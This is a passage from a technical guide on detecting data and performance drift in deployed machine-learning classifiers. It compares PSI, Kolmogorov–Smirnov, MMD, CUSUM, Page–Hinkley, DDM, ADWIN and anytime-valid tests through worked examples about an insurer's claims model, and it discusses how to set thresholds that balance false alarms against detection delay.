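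Singh recommends KS as a default for tabular data, partly because it raised an alarm on fewer than 1 of the 30 days without drift. That result needs checking, because 14 independent tests, each at the 5% level, should have raised an alarm on about 15 of those days. Singh's counts are also identical with and without the Bonferroni correction, which suggests that the software applied the correction in both runs. Singh also gives the corrected level for 14 features as 0.007, but it should be 0.0036.

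D is least sensitive at the ends of a distribution. Suppose very large repair estimates double from 2% to 4% of claims. The largest gap this creates may be only 0.02, below the threshold of 0.038 for a week's 1,400 claims. A simple count would detect the increase, because 56 very large estimates is more than five standard deviations above the usual 28. PSI with fifths would probably miss it, since these claims already fall in the highest bin. An insurer that cares about expensive claims should give them their own bin.

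The test also assumes continuous values. Potgieter and colleagues note that for binned data, the correct threshold for D depends on the reference distribution. The type of damage has no natural order, so D would depend on how the categories were numbered. A chi-square test suits an input like this better.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Bins and cumulative shares work for one input at a time, but not for photographs or text. A neural network can convert each photograph into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that similar photographs get similar lists. Testing each number separately would require hundreds of tests and could still miss a change in how the numbers vary together.

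Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. It needs a kernel k, a function that measures the similarity of two embeddings. The usual Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance² / 2σ²), gives 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The squared statistic is

MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the current data − 2 × average k between the two

Suppose the insurer starts collecting photographs of damage. If the average similarity is 0.60 between pairs of old photographs, 0.58 between pairs of new ones, and 0.50 between an old and a new one, then MMD² = 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If old and new photographs came from the same distribution, MMD² would be close to zero.

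The software sets the threshold by shuffling. It pools the old and new photographs, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². It repeats this (100 times in Singh's setup) and raises an alarm if the real split gives a larger value than about 95% of the random splits.

MMD's weak point is the choice of σ, the distance over which similarity fades. Every photograph resembles only itself if σ is far too small, and all photographs look alike if it is far too large. In Singh's test, MMD with a default kernel detected almost none of the shifts, even when everyone's age in the census data rose by up to 20 years. Only one of the 14 features had moved, so the other 13 diluted the change. Survey weights in the dataset also run into the hundreds of thousands, and Singh does not mention rescaling the features, so that column may have dominated the distances. A poor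 result on raw tabular data is therefore weak evidence about MMD on embeddings, whose numbers have more comparable scales.

### CUSUM

Each evening, a batch test evaluates only that day's data. If the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the insurer should expect 30 errors a day instead of 20, but even at the 10% rate, about one day in seven has 25 or more by chance. Several such days in a row are strong evidence that the rate has risen, but the test doesn't combine evidence across days.

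TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* credits the cumulative sum (CUSUM) to E. S. Page (1954) and describes it as the sequential counterpart of the likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses. Here, the hypotheses are an error rate of 10% under normal operation and 15% after a change.

An error is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 times as probable after the change as before, and a correct answer is 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.944 times as probable. If claims are independent, the ratio for a series of claims is the product of these factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, to which each claim i contributes a score s_i:

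error: s = ln(0.15/0.10) = +0.405

correct answer: s = ln(0.85/0.90) = −0.057

If the insurer knew that a change had begun with claim k, it could add up the scores from k to the latest claim n. A high total would favour the change. It does not know k, so it uses the starting point that gives the highest total. It need not try every starting point again after each claim. The best start for claim n is either the best start for claim n − 1 or claim n itself, and if every start gives a negative total, the data favour no change and the total is set at zero. This leaves a single number to store:

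g_n = max(0, g_{n−1} + s_n)

The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold h. At an error rate of 10%, the average score is 0.10 × 0.405 − 0.90 × 0.057 = −0.011 per claim, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. At 15%, the average is +0.012 per claim, or about +2.4 a day.

The insurer receives outcomes in daily lots, so it can update the sum each evening. A day with d errors changes it by 0.405 × d − 0.057 × (200 − d), which is positive from 25 errors upwards. Suppose h is 7 and storms raise the error rate to 15% on day 1:

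| Claims from | Outcomes arrive | Errors | Change in sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day −1 | Day 6 | 18 | −3.1 | 0 |
| Day 0 | Day 7 | 23 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Day 1 | Day 8 | 29 | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| Day 2 | Day 9 | 33 | +3.8 | 5.8 |
| Day 3 | Day 10 | 24 | −0.3 | 5.5 |
| Day 4 | Day 11 | 31 | +2.9 | 8.4, alarm |

Day 3 looks almost normal on its own and reduces the sum only slightly. The alarm comes on the evening of day 11, after outcomes for 800 affected claims. The insurer's original rule, which requires the 7-day error rate to exceed 13% on three evenings in a row, would on average raise the alarm for the same storm on day 14. After the end of windscreen cover, when the error rate is 19%, the sum grows by about 6 a day and the alarm comes on day 9, compared with day 12 under the original rule. These comparisons don't establish which rule is better, because the two have different false-alarm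 rates.

TU Berlin cites proofs by Lorden (1971) and Moustakides (1986) that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case expected delay of any procedure with the same false-alarm rate. The result holds only when the two error rates in the formula are the true ones. If the error rate settles at 12%, the average score is −0.002 per claim, so the sum tends to fall even though the classifier has become worse, and only a chance cluster of errors will take it past the threshold. With this pair of rates, the sum tends to rise only when the true error rate is above 12.4%. An insurer that wants to catch a rise to 12% has to put 12% into the formula and accept a longer wait, because each claim then provides less evidence.

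The scores also assume that claims are independent. One hailstorm can produce fifty similar claims that the classifier gets wrong for the same reason, and CUSUM counts them as fifty independent pieces of evidence.

A sum built this way detects only rises. According to *The CUSUM algorithm* (2014), a review of the method, Page proposed both one-sided and two-sided forms. The two-sided form runs a second sum to detect falls. A sudden fall in the error rate also matters, since it might mean that adjusters have begun to copy the classifier's answers.

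### The Page–Hinkley variant

CUSUM needs a known normal error rate. The Page–Hinkley test estimates it from the stream. For each new value x_i, it subtracts the average of all values so far, x̄_i, and a small allowance δ, and it adds up the results:

m_n = Σ (x_i − x̄_i − δ)

It also records the lowest value this sum has reached, and raises an alarm when the current sum exceeds that minimum by more than λ. The allowance makes the sum drift downwards in normal operation, so small fluctuations do not build up.

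When errors are coded as 1 and correct answers as 0, the Page–Hinkley test is nearly the same calculation as CUSUM. The two CUSUM scores in the example above differ by 0.463, and dividing both by that difference gives 1 − 0.124 for an error and 0 − 0.124 for a correct answer. The example is therefore a Page–Hinkley test with the average fixed at 0.10, δ = 0.024 and λ = 15. It raises an alarm after about 15 more errors than a 12.4% error rate would produce.

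Page–Hinkley also works on signals other than errors, such as daily average confidence, and doesn't need a formula for their probabilities. But its running average moves with slow drift, which makes the drift look smaller. If the error rate starts at 10% when monitoring begins and rises by half a percentage point a week, it reaches 15% after ten weeks, but the running average is 12.5%. The test then measures an excess of 2.5 points instead of 5.

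### DDM and its long memory

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) turns the same error stream into two alarm levels. In the original paper, Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, designed it for models that learn continuously, whose error rate should fall or stay level as long as the data do not change. A rise is then a sign of drift. After i cases, the detector calculates the error rate so far and its standard deviation:

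p_i = errors so far / i

s_i = √(p_i × (1 − p_i) / i)

It stores the values of p and s from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest, as p_min and s_min. Then it applies two thresholds:

warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

drift: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

When the error rate reaches the warning level, the system starts storing cases. If the rate goes on to reach the drift level, the system trains a new model on the cases stored since the warning. If the rate falls back below the warning level first, the system treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the current model. The stored cases give the team a training set that begins near the change, which CUSUM and PSI don't supply by default.

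DDM averages errors over the whole history since the last reset, so a long period of low error delays the alarm. Suppose the classifier has an error rate of exactly 10% for 1,000 claims and then 15%. At the change, s_min is √(0.09/1,000) = 0.0095, and the drift level is 0.10 + 3 × 0.0095 = 0.1285. After 700 more claims, the overall error rate is (100 + 105)/1,700 = 0.1206 and its standard deviation is 0.0079. Their sum just reaches 0.1285, so DDM signals drift about 700 claims after the change.

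After 10,000 clean claims, s_min is only 0.003 and the drift level falls to 0.109, but the new errors are averaged with ten times as many old claims. The detector needs about 1,400 new claims to reach the drift level, at which point the overall error rate is (1,000 + 210)/11,400 = 0.1061 and its standard deviation is 0.0029. The insurer would wait a week for the alarm instead of three and a half days. After a clean year of 73,000 claims, the delay would be about 3,400 claims, or 17 days, on top of the label delay.

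Slow drift makes this worse. If the error rate rises by half a percentage point a week after 10,000 clean claims, DDM reaches the drift level after about 8,300 more claims. By then, six weeks have passed and the error rate is 13%.

The original experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem because the eight artificial datasets changed after every 1,000 examples, so the detector never had much history to dilute the new errors. DDM helped some models a great deal and others only a little. A neural network's final error on one dataset fell from 48.9% to 1.9%, while a perceptron, a simpler linear model, did slightly worse with detection on three of the eight. On Australian electricity prices, a decision tree trained on the data that DDM selected had an error of 10.4% on the last day, compared with 18.7% when trained on all past data. The 10.4% error matched the best result from an exhaustive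 search over starting dates, which used the test answers.

The formula is also unreliable at the start of a stream, because it relies on a normal approximation that needs more than 30 cases. Even if the insurer waits for 30 claims, a classifier with a 10% error rate has a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of having made no mistakes by then. Both stored minimums are then zero, and the next error is enough to reach the drift level. A warm-up of several hundred claims removes most of this risk. Resetting the history every few months would limit the detection delay that comes with a long history.

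### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, lets the data decide how much history to keep. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. It stores a window of recent values, which grows while the average stays stable and shrinks when the average changes. After each new value, it does the following:

1. It splits the window into an older part of n₀ values and a newer part of n₁ values, and calculates the average of each.
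2. It compares the difference between the averages with a limit, ε, that depends on n₀ and n₁.
3. It repeats the comparison for other possible splits.
4. If any difference exceeds its limit, it drops the oldest values and checks again, until no split exceeds the limit.

The user sets only δ, the accepted probability that the window shrinks at a given step although the average has not changed. The simplest version takes its limit from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of values between 0 and 1 can stray from its expectation. With n = n₀ + n₁ and m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), the limit is

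ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) )

Dividing δ by n, as the formula does inside the logarithm, corrects for testing up to n splits.

Suppose the window holds 1,000 claims from before the storm and 1,000 from after it, and δ is 0.002. Then m = 500, ln(4 × 2,000/0.002) = 15.2 and ε = √(15.2/1,000) = 0.123. The error rate has risen by 0.05, less than half of ε, so ADWIN keeps all 2,000 claims and raises no alarm. If the window held equal numbers of claims from before and after the storm, an alarm would require about 6,850 from after it, or 34 days of claims.

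Hoeffding's inequality is so cautious because it allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25, which an error rate of 50% would produce. Here, the overall error rate is 12.5% and the variance σ² is only 0.125 × 0.875 = 0.109. Bifet and Gavaldà therefore give a second limit that uses the observed variance:

ε = √( (2/m) × σ² × ln(2n/δ) ) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2n/δ)

For the same 2,000 claims, the limit is 0.080 + 0.019 = 0.099. The 5-point rise still goes undetected, but detecting it would take about 3,600 claims on each side instead of 6,850. Common software lowers the limit further. The Python library River, for instance, checks only some of the splits and divides δ by ln n instead of n. This reduces the limit to 0.074, which is still too high to detect the 5-point rise.

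### Choosing between detectors

A long history makes DDM slower to detect a change, because it averages new errors with old ones, but it makes ADWIN's comparison of new data with old data more precise. The following table shows how many claims at a 15% error rate each detector needs to raise an alarm after a clean period at 10%. It assumes that errors arrive at exactly the expected rate, and uses h = 7 for CUSUM and the variance-based limit with δ = 0.002 for ADWIN.

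| Clean claims before the change | CUSUM | DDM | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 570 | 700 | Never |
| 10,000 | 570 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| 73,000 (one year) | 570 | 3,400 | 1,800 |

With only 1,000 clean claims, ADWIN can't detect a 5-point difference however many new claims arrive, because the old average remains too uncertain. CUSUM takes the same time in every row because the insurer has supplied the normal rate and the size of the rise. It would lose that advantage if either figure were wrong. The detectors also differ in how often they raise false alarms, so the table can't be used to rank them.

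The older detectors are still in use. Lu and colleagues compare their own method against baselines that include DDM, Page–Hinkley and KSWIN, which applies the KS test to a moving window. They also cite a 2022 finding that different statistical tests can lead to similar model accuracy once their thresholds are calibrated. If that holds generally, the choice of detector matters less than its settings, as long as the detector's assumptions fit the signal.

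| Detector | What it assumes | What the user sets | What it is slow to see or misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | Fixed bins that suit the input, enough cases in each | Bins, batch size, cut-off | Shifts within a bin, changes in how inputs relate to each other |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | One continuous input, independent cases | Significance level, batch size | Changes among extreme values, changes in how inputs relate |
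| MMD | Distances between cases that reflect real similarity | Kernel, σ, significance level, number of shuffles | A shift in one of many dimensions |
| CUSUM | Known error rates before and after the change, independent cases | Both rates, threshold h | Rises much smaller than the one in the formula |
| Page–Hinkley | A stable average at the start | Allowance δ, threshold λ | Slow drift that the running average absorbs |
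| DDM | An error rate that stays level or falls without drift | Warning and drift levels, warm-up | Any modest rise after a long clean history, slow drift most of all |
| ADWIN | Independent values within a known range | δ | Small changes when either part of the window is short |

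## Setting the threshold: false alarms against delay

A lower threshold makes a detector react sooner to a real change, but it also causes more false alarms. To choose a threshold, a team has to quantify both effects, using the detection delay for the first and the average run length for the second. The average run length is the average number of observations until an alarm, which is a false alarm if nothing has changed.

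A CUSUM's false alarms arrive at roughly random times. If its average run length is a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63% in the first year and 8% in the first month. A company that runs 20 such monitors should expect about 20 false alarms a year.

### The price of a longer run length

Raising CUSUM's threshold h increases the delay in proportion, but it increases the average run length exponentially. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the average run length is at least e^h observations. He also proved that, when false alarms have to be rare, no detector can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than

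delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

where D is the average score per observation after the change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two states). For a rise in the insurer's error rate from 10% to 15%, D is about 0.0122.

The insurer scores 73,000 claims a year. To guarantee an average of at least a year between false alarms, it can set h to ln 73,000 ≈ 11.2, and the delay is then about 915 claims. A guarantee of ten years needs a threshold of 13.5 and costs about 1,100 claims. Ten times fewer false alarms therefore cost less than one extra day. The size of the change matters far more:

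| Error rate after the change | Delay with at least 1 year between false alarms | Delay with at least 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5,330 claims (27 days) | 6,420 claims (32 days) |
| 15% | 915 claims (4.6 days) | 1,100 claims (5.5 days) |
| 20% | 250 claims (1.3 days) | 300 claims (1.5 days) |

Each row assumes that the insurer used that row's error rate in the formula. The entries exclude the 7-day label delay. If the error rate rises to 15% on day 1, the alarm comes on the evening of day 12 with the one-year guarantee and on the evening of day 13 with the ten-year guarantee.

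The guarantee is very cautious. Lorden's argument treats every claim as the start of a separate test, each with its own small chance of a false alarm. Tests that start a few claims apart share nearly all their evidence, so their false alarms mostly coincide. A closer calculation for error rates of 10% and 15% gives an average run length of about 110 × e^h claims. A threshold of 6.5 is then enough to limit false alarms to one a year, and the delay falls from 915 claims to about 530. The threshold of 7 in the earlier storm example gives one false alarm in about 20 months, and 11.2 gives one in about 110 years. Under either formula, making the average run length ten times longer adds about 190 claims to the delay.

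The insurer's original rule requires the 7-day error rate to exceed 13% on three evenings in a row. If claims are independent, chance alone would trigger it less than once in a century. A CUSUM with h = 12 gives false alarms about as rarely, but it would detect the storm on about day 12 instead of day 14, and the end of windscreen cover on day 9 instead of day 12. With h = 6.5, it would detect the storm on day 10. The original rule is slow partly because it uses the evidence inefficiently and partly because it is stricter than the insurer needs.

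### Checking the run length on real data

Two of the assumptions behind these numbers can fail badly. One is that the normal error rate is exactly 10%. The insurer measured it on 18,000 claims, which leaves a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the true rate is 10.4%, a CUSUM with h = 6.5 raises a false alarm every five months instead of once a year.

The other assumption is that claims are independent. If storms and holidays cluster the errors enough to double the variance of the error count, the average run length falls from a year to roughly a month. A threshold from a formula is only a starting point, so the insurer should replay past data through the detector to see how often it fires.

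A short replay can't confirm a long run length. If a detector raises no alarms in 90 days of clean data, it could still average one false alarm every 30 days, at the 95% confidence level. The insurer can build a longer history by drawing whole weeks at random from the clean period and joining them together. Drawing weeks rather than single claims preserves most of the clustering. The longer history still won't include any kind of storm that didn't occur in those 90 days.

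### Many tests and few real changes

The 14 uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests from the previous section have a 51% chance of a false alarm each evening, so their average run length is two days. The Bonferroni correction reduces that chance to about 5%, which still produces a false alarm every 20 days on average, because it corrects for testing 14 inputs but not for repeating the tests on all 365 evenings of the year.

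For one false alarm a year, each test needs a level of about 1/(14 × 365), or 0.02%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold for a day's 200 claims then rises from 0.126 to 0.153. The shift in repair estimates from the earlier example, with a largest gap of 0.15 at the bin edges, might no longer trigger an alarm. Testing once a week is a better way to keep false alarms to one a year. With 1,400 claims per test and 52 rounds of tests a year, the threshold falls to 0.053, but the wait for the next test can be up to a week.

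These calculations treat the 14 inputs as independent. Related inputs, such as the repair estimate and the value of the car, tend to raise false alarms on the same evenings. The true chance is then below 51%, and the corrected thresholds are stricter than necessary.

Even a detector with good error rates produces mostly false alarms if real changes are rare. Suppose drift is present on 1 day in 100, and a daily test detects it 90% of the time and fires on 5% of normal days. Over 10,000 days:

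- 100 days have drift, and the test fires on 90 of them.
- 9,900 days are normal, and the test fires on 495 of them.
- Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are real.

Making the test more sensitive hardly increases the share of alarms that are real. Even if the test caught every drift, that share would be 17%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 65%. When most alarms are false, people stop responding to them. Singh describes engineers who begin to ignore or disable the monitoring.

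The chi-square approximation for PSI can show that a cut-off is too low to prevent frequent false alarms, but it can't show that a cut-off is safe for real features with sparse bins. In Singh's drift-free simulation with a cut-off of 0.2, the approximation correctly predicts constant alarms at a batch size of 50, but almost any calculation would. At 150, it predicts 0.2 alarm days in 30, while the simulation produced about 12.

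The same experiment measured sensitivity by gradually raising the ages in the data. At 200 cases a day, PSI raised an alarm on 40% of the drift days for a 5-year shift, and its first alarm came after 5.2 days on average. The figures for KS were 30% and 7.4 days. But PSI also had 1.6 false-alarm days in 30, compared with 0.2 for KS. For a 20-year shift, KS was slightly faster and more sensitive than PSI, so PSI's extra false alarms brought no advantage.

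Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms but somewhat reduced sensitivity. A stricter significance level must detect less, but this experiment did not measure the trade-off. The false-alarm counts mentioned earlier were identical, and the sensitivity results include no corrected runs.

### Persistence rules

A persistence rule also reduces false alarms at the cost of delay. Suppose the insurer counts errors among each day's 200 claims and treats 28 or more as a crossing. At the normal error rate of 10%, this happens on 4.3% of days. At 15%, it happens on 68% of days, and at 12%, on 22%. If days are independent, the averages are:

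| Crossings required in a row | Interval between false alarms | Delay at 15% | Delay at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 days | 1.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 2 | 18 months | 3.6 days | 25 days |
| 3 | 35 years | 6.7 days | 4 months |

The delays exclude the label delay. The rule works well for a large change, adding only two days of delay while reducing false alarms from one every three weeks to one every year and a half. It delays detection of a small change much longer, because a single day with 27 errors resets the count. A CUSUM built for a rise to 15% detects that rise in about 3 days at the second row's run length and about 4 days at the third row's. It is faster than the rule because a day with 27 errors still adds to the sum, and a day with 40 adds more than a day with 28.

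The table does not show the protection against real one-day events, such as a hailstorm or a batch of claims that an adjuster settled wrongly. A single bad enough day can push a CUSUM over its threshold.

The calculation does not hold when windows overlap. Suppose a 7-day error rate is checked every evening and exceeds its threshold by chance on 5% of evenings. After one chance crossing, the next evening's rate is also above the threshold more than half the time, compared with 5% for separate windows. Three crossings in a row then occur on nearly 2% of evenings instead of 0.01%. To get the protection in the table, the insurer would have to compare separate weeks, so three crossings would take three weeks.

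Li, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling*, use a different safeguard. Their system looks for rare anomalies in a data stream without labels. It contains several neural networks that learn to reproduce normal inputs, and each has a drift detector that compares recent reproduction errors with older ones. The safeguard has three parts:

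1. When a detector's p-value falls below a warning level, the system starts storing new cases.
2. If no detector reaches the stricter alarm level before an expiry time, the system treats the warning as false and deletes the stored cases.
3. If a set number of detectors reach the alarm level, the system declares drift and trains new networks on the stored cases.

The detectors use windows of different lengths, so a brief disturbance that fills a short window may hardly affect a long one. Requiring the detectors to agree can therefore reject a false alarm without waiting for several more windows. But the detectors all take their data from the same stream, so their votes share data, as consecutive 7-day windows do, and five votes provide much less evidence than five independent tests would.

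### A threshold sweep

Roy and colleagues measured false alarms and detection delay for a CUSUM in their synthetic medical benchmark. Their monitor tracks the gap in error rates between patients with public or no insurance and patients with commercial insurance, with one value per window of 1,200 patients. The first 8 windows supply the baseline mean and standard deviation σ, and the threshold is a multiple of σ, with a minimum of 0.15. After 20 windows, the researchers made the model miss more of the true cases among patients with public or no insurance. They repeated this for 16 simulated diseases in each of three randomly generated cohorts, for a total of 48 runs.

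| Threshold | Shifts detected | Mean delay when detected | False alarms | Average run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 41 of 48 | 1.46 windows | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6σ | 40 of 48 | 2.50 windows | 27 | 21 windows |
| 8σ | 38 of 48 | 2.87 windows | 11 | 52 windows |

The pattern fits the theory. Each equal step in the threshold multiplies the average run length by 2 to 2.5 and adds about one window or less to the delay. The mean delay grows from about 1,800 to 3,400 patients. These delays exclude the shifts that the monitor missed, so they understate how much the strictest setting impairs detection.

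The cohorts differed widely from the averages. At 6σ, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and 7 of the 8 missed shifts came from another. The run length was about 7 windows in the cohort with the false alarms, and the other two had no false alarms in 384 windows, so the overall figure of 21 windows does not describe any of the three. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population may not transfer to another.

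The short baseline is probably part of the cause. With σ at about 0.05, the mean of 8 windows has a standard error of about 0.018. The monitor subtracts an allowance of only 0.005 per window to keep the sum from drifting upwards. If the baseline mean is one standard error too low, the sum grows by about 0.013 per window even when nothing is wrong, and reaches the average 6σ threshold of 0.31 within 24 windows. A threshold based on σ can't correct an error in the mean. It also makes shifts harder to detect in noisy data. The cohort with most of the missed shifts had the largest σ and so received the highest threshold.

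Roy and colleagues do not recommend a default multiple. They advise choosing a target run length in advance, calibrating the threshold on normal data from the population where the model will run, and recalibrating when that population changes. For the insurer, a new region or a new line of insurance would be a reason to recalibrate.

### Tests that stay valid at every check

A 5% significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the team runs it once, on a sample whose size was set in advance. Each time the team adds new data and tests again, it has another chance of a false alarm. With equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 checks and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue.

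An anytime-valid test avoids this. Its false-alarm guarantee covers all checks together, however many there are. The simplest version is a bet against the claim that the error rate is still 10%:

1. The insurer starts with an imaginary capital of 1.
2. It multiplies the capital by 1.5 after each error and by 0.944 after each correct answer.
3. It raises an alarm if the capital ever reaches 20.

At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1, so the game is fair (a martingale) and the capital does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), if the capital in a fair game cannot go below zero, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. The insurer can therefore check after every claim for decades, and the total chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%.

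The logarithms of 1.5 and 0.944 are the two CUSUM scores, so this test is a CUSUM that never resets to zero. If the error rate is 15% from the first day, the capital reaches 20 after about 245 claims. But after a clean year, the capital has shrunk almost to nothing and would take most of another year to recover.

#### A tolerance for harmless change

The betting test raises an alarm for any lasting rise that makes its capital grow, and the insurer has to name an error rate in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, instead let the user state how much extra error is acceptable. Their test should raise an alarm only if

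new risk > old risk + ε_tol

where risk is the average loss, such as the error rate, and ε_tol is the tolerance. The test has three steps:

1. It uses labelled cases from before deployment to calculate an upper confidence bound on the old risk.
2. After each new labelled case or batch, it calculates a lower confidence bound on the new risk. This bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough to be correct at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability.
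3. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on the new risk exceeds the upper bound on the old risk plus the tolerance.

From its 18,000 claims, the insurer calculates an upper bound of about 10.4% on its old error rate. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, it gets an alarm once the lower bound on the new rate exceeds 12.4%. A shift that raises the error rate to 11.5% counts as harmless, and the chance that it ever causes an alarm is at most δ, which the user sets. Users can also define the tolerance as a percentage of the old risk, or replace it with a fixed limit such as 80% accuracy.

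The guarantee requires independent cases and losses with a known maximum. It doesn't require the new data to follow a single stable distribution, so it allows slow drift, and labels may arrive late. The intervals must be wider than for a one-time test, which lengthens the delay before an alarm.

The basic test for drifting data also averages the risk over all cases since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly to a late change. If the error rate jumps to 19% after a clean year, the overall average needs more than 20,000 claims, or over three months, to pass even 12%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. But each new test can raise a false alarm, so δ no longer bounds the chance of one over an unlimited period. The procedure guarantees only an average run length of at least 1/δ. For one false alarm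 a year, δ must be 1/73,000. The same bound gave the CUSUM threshold of 11.2.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), by Shekhar and Ramdas, builds a detector from two confidence sequences, one running forwards from the start of monitoring and the other backwards from the latest case. The detector signals a change when the two intervals do not overlap, because no single error rate can then explain both the old and the recent data. For harmful shifts, Shekhar and Ramdas show that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the shift raises the average loss, so long delays occur mainly for the shifts that do the least damage per day.

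#### Conformal test martingales

Another family of anytime-valid tests checks whether new cases look like a random continuation of the old ones. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, applies these conformal test martingales to the decision to retrain. They work as follows:

1. A score measures how unusual each case is, for example how little confidence the classifier had in the outcome that turned out to be correct.
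2. The rank of the new score among all scores so far becomes a p-value between 0 and 1. If the order of the cases is random, every p-value is equally likely.
3. The test bets against this. It might multiply its capital by 1.2 when the p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.8 when it is above.

If 60% of the p-values fall below 0.5 after a change, the capital grows by about 2% per case on average and reaches 20 times its starting value after about 150 cases. The method doesn't require a model of the data or a known error rate.

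Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such a test raises an alarm for any departure from random order, harmful or not. A run of easy hail claims would eventually trigger it even though the classifier's error rate had fallen. They add that the result depends heavily on the choice of score. A poor choice can hide a change. If the insurer used the repair estimate as the score, the end of windscreen cover would leave every p-value as likely as before. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) examines change-points that a given score hides in this way. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) concentrates on speed and seeks the best achievable detection without assumptions about the distribution of the data.

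#### Fewer labels

Tests of the new risk need outcomes, which the insurer receives a week late. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), by Amoukou and colleagues, replaces the missing outcomes with estimates from a second model that predicts where the first one is wrong. This removes the delay, but how often the test raises false alarms and how well it detects harmful shifts now depend on the second model. Like the label-free estimates described earlier, the test can't detect the end of windscreen cover.

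Combining such estimates with a small audit closes this gap. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) takes this approach. The general method is to estimate the error rate on all cases without using labels, then add the average difference between the true and estimated error on the labelled cases. Suppose the label-free estimate is 10% both for all recent claims and for the audited ones. If the audited claims have a true error rate of 19%, the correction is 9 points and the corrected rate is 19%. Good estimates need only small corrections that vary little, so the insurer can audit fewer claims for the same precision. The corrected rate is still right on average if the estimates are poor, but the method then saves little auditing.

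### Thresholds that adapt

The thresholds described so far are fixed, but some systems adjust theirs automatically. The training platform Modyn, for example, can set its threshold at a percentile of past drift scores. This controls how often the trigger fires, but not whether the response helps. Lu and colleagues argue that the threshold should depend on the model's accuracy after the response.

Perfect detection can reduce accuracy. Suppose a new state lasts for a single case. A perfect detector would reset the model for the new state and reset it again when the old state returned. A detector that missed the change would lead to one error and no resets. If the new state were permanent, the perfect detector would be better, so no single threshold can be best for both brief and permanent changes.

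Their Dynamic Threshold Determination algorithm uses each alarm as an experiment. When the detector's statistic crosses the threshold, the algorithm runs three models in parallel:

| Model | Assumption | New threshold if this model wins |
|---|---|---|
| The current model, not reset | The alarm was false | Slightly above the value that caused the alarm |
| A model adapted to the latest batch | The alarm came at the right time | Unchanged |
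| A model adapted one batch earlier | The alarm came too late | The statistic's value in the previous batch |

After a few more batches (Lu and colleagues suggest three), the system deploys the model with the highest average accuracy and uses that model's threshold from then on. Running three models roughly triples the computation during the comparison.

The adaptive threshold had its most striking result on a dataset of 58,000 flights, where the model has to predict delays. Compared with the usual threshold, it cut the alarms raised by a detector called HDDM-W from 36 to 3 over 58 batches and increased mean accuracy from 48.64% to 58.31%. Much of the accuracy gain probably came from keeping what the model had already learned, because the classifier, a naive Bayes model, learned from every batch but started from scratch after each alarm. The gain was much smaller when the same classifier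 trained only after alarms (48.62% to 49.88%) and when a decision tree learned from every batch (61.11% to 61.55%).

Across the other datasets and detectors, the adaptive threshold usually helped, often by about a percentage point, but sometimes it hurt. On the flight data, a naive Bayes model that used the HDDM-A detector and trained only after alarms fell from 55.62% to 52.17%. Lu and colleagues attribute such losses to the short comparison, which a candidate can win by chance. The insurer would face the same problem, with only 600 claims in three days. If two candidates disagree on 10% of them, chance alone moves the difference in their error rates by about 1.3 percentage points, so the comparison could not reliably identify a model that is 1 point better.

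Label delay would also slow the comparison. Collecting three days of new claims and waiting for their outcomes would take 10 days. The insurer could shorten this to about 3 days by having all three models score the stored claims that are still awaiting outcomes.

The theory behind the algorithm is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The abstract claims a proof that an adaptive threshold can outperform any fixed one, and the introduction calls it strictly superior. The third theorem states only that the best changing threshold is at least as good as the best fixed one, which must be true because a fixed threshold is a special case of a changing one. The proof divides the stream into segments with one drift each and picks the best threshold for each segment in hindsight. This gives a strict advantage only if no single threshold is best in every segment. The proof does not cover the algorithm,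 which has to choose thresholds without knowing the future, so the evidence for the algorithm comes from the experiments.

The update rule can also leave the threshold too high, because the algorithm changes it only after an alarm. Suppose a hailstorm briefly pushes the insurer's weekly error rate to 16%, 6 points above normal. The storm passes, the current model wins the comparison, and the threshold rises from 3 points to just over 6. A later, permanent 5-point rise in the error rate would never cross the threshold, so no comparison would take place and nothing would lower it. Capping the threshold at the largest rise the insurer is willing to leave undetected would prevent this.

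## When acting on an alarm is worth its cost

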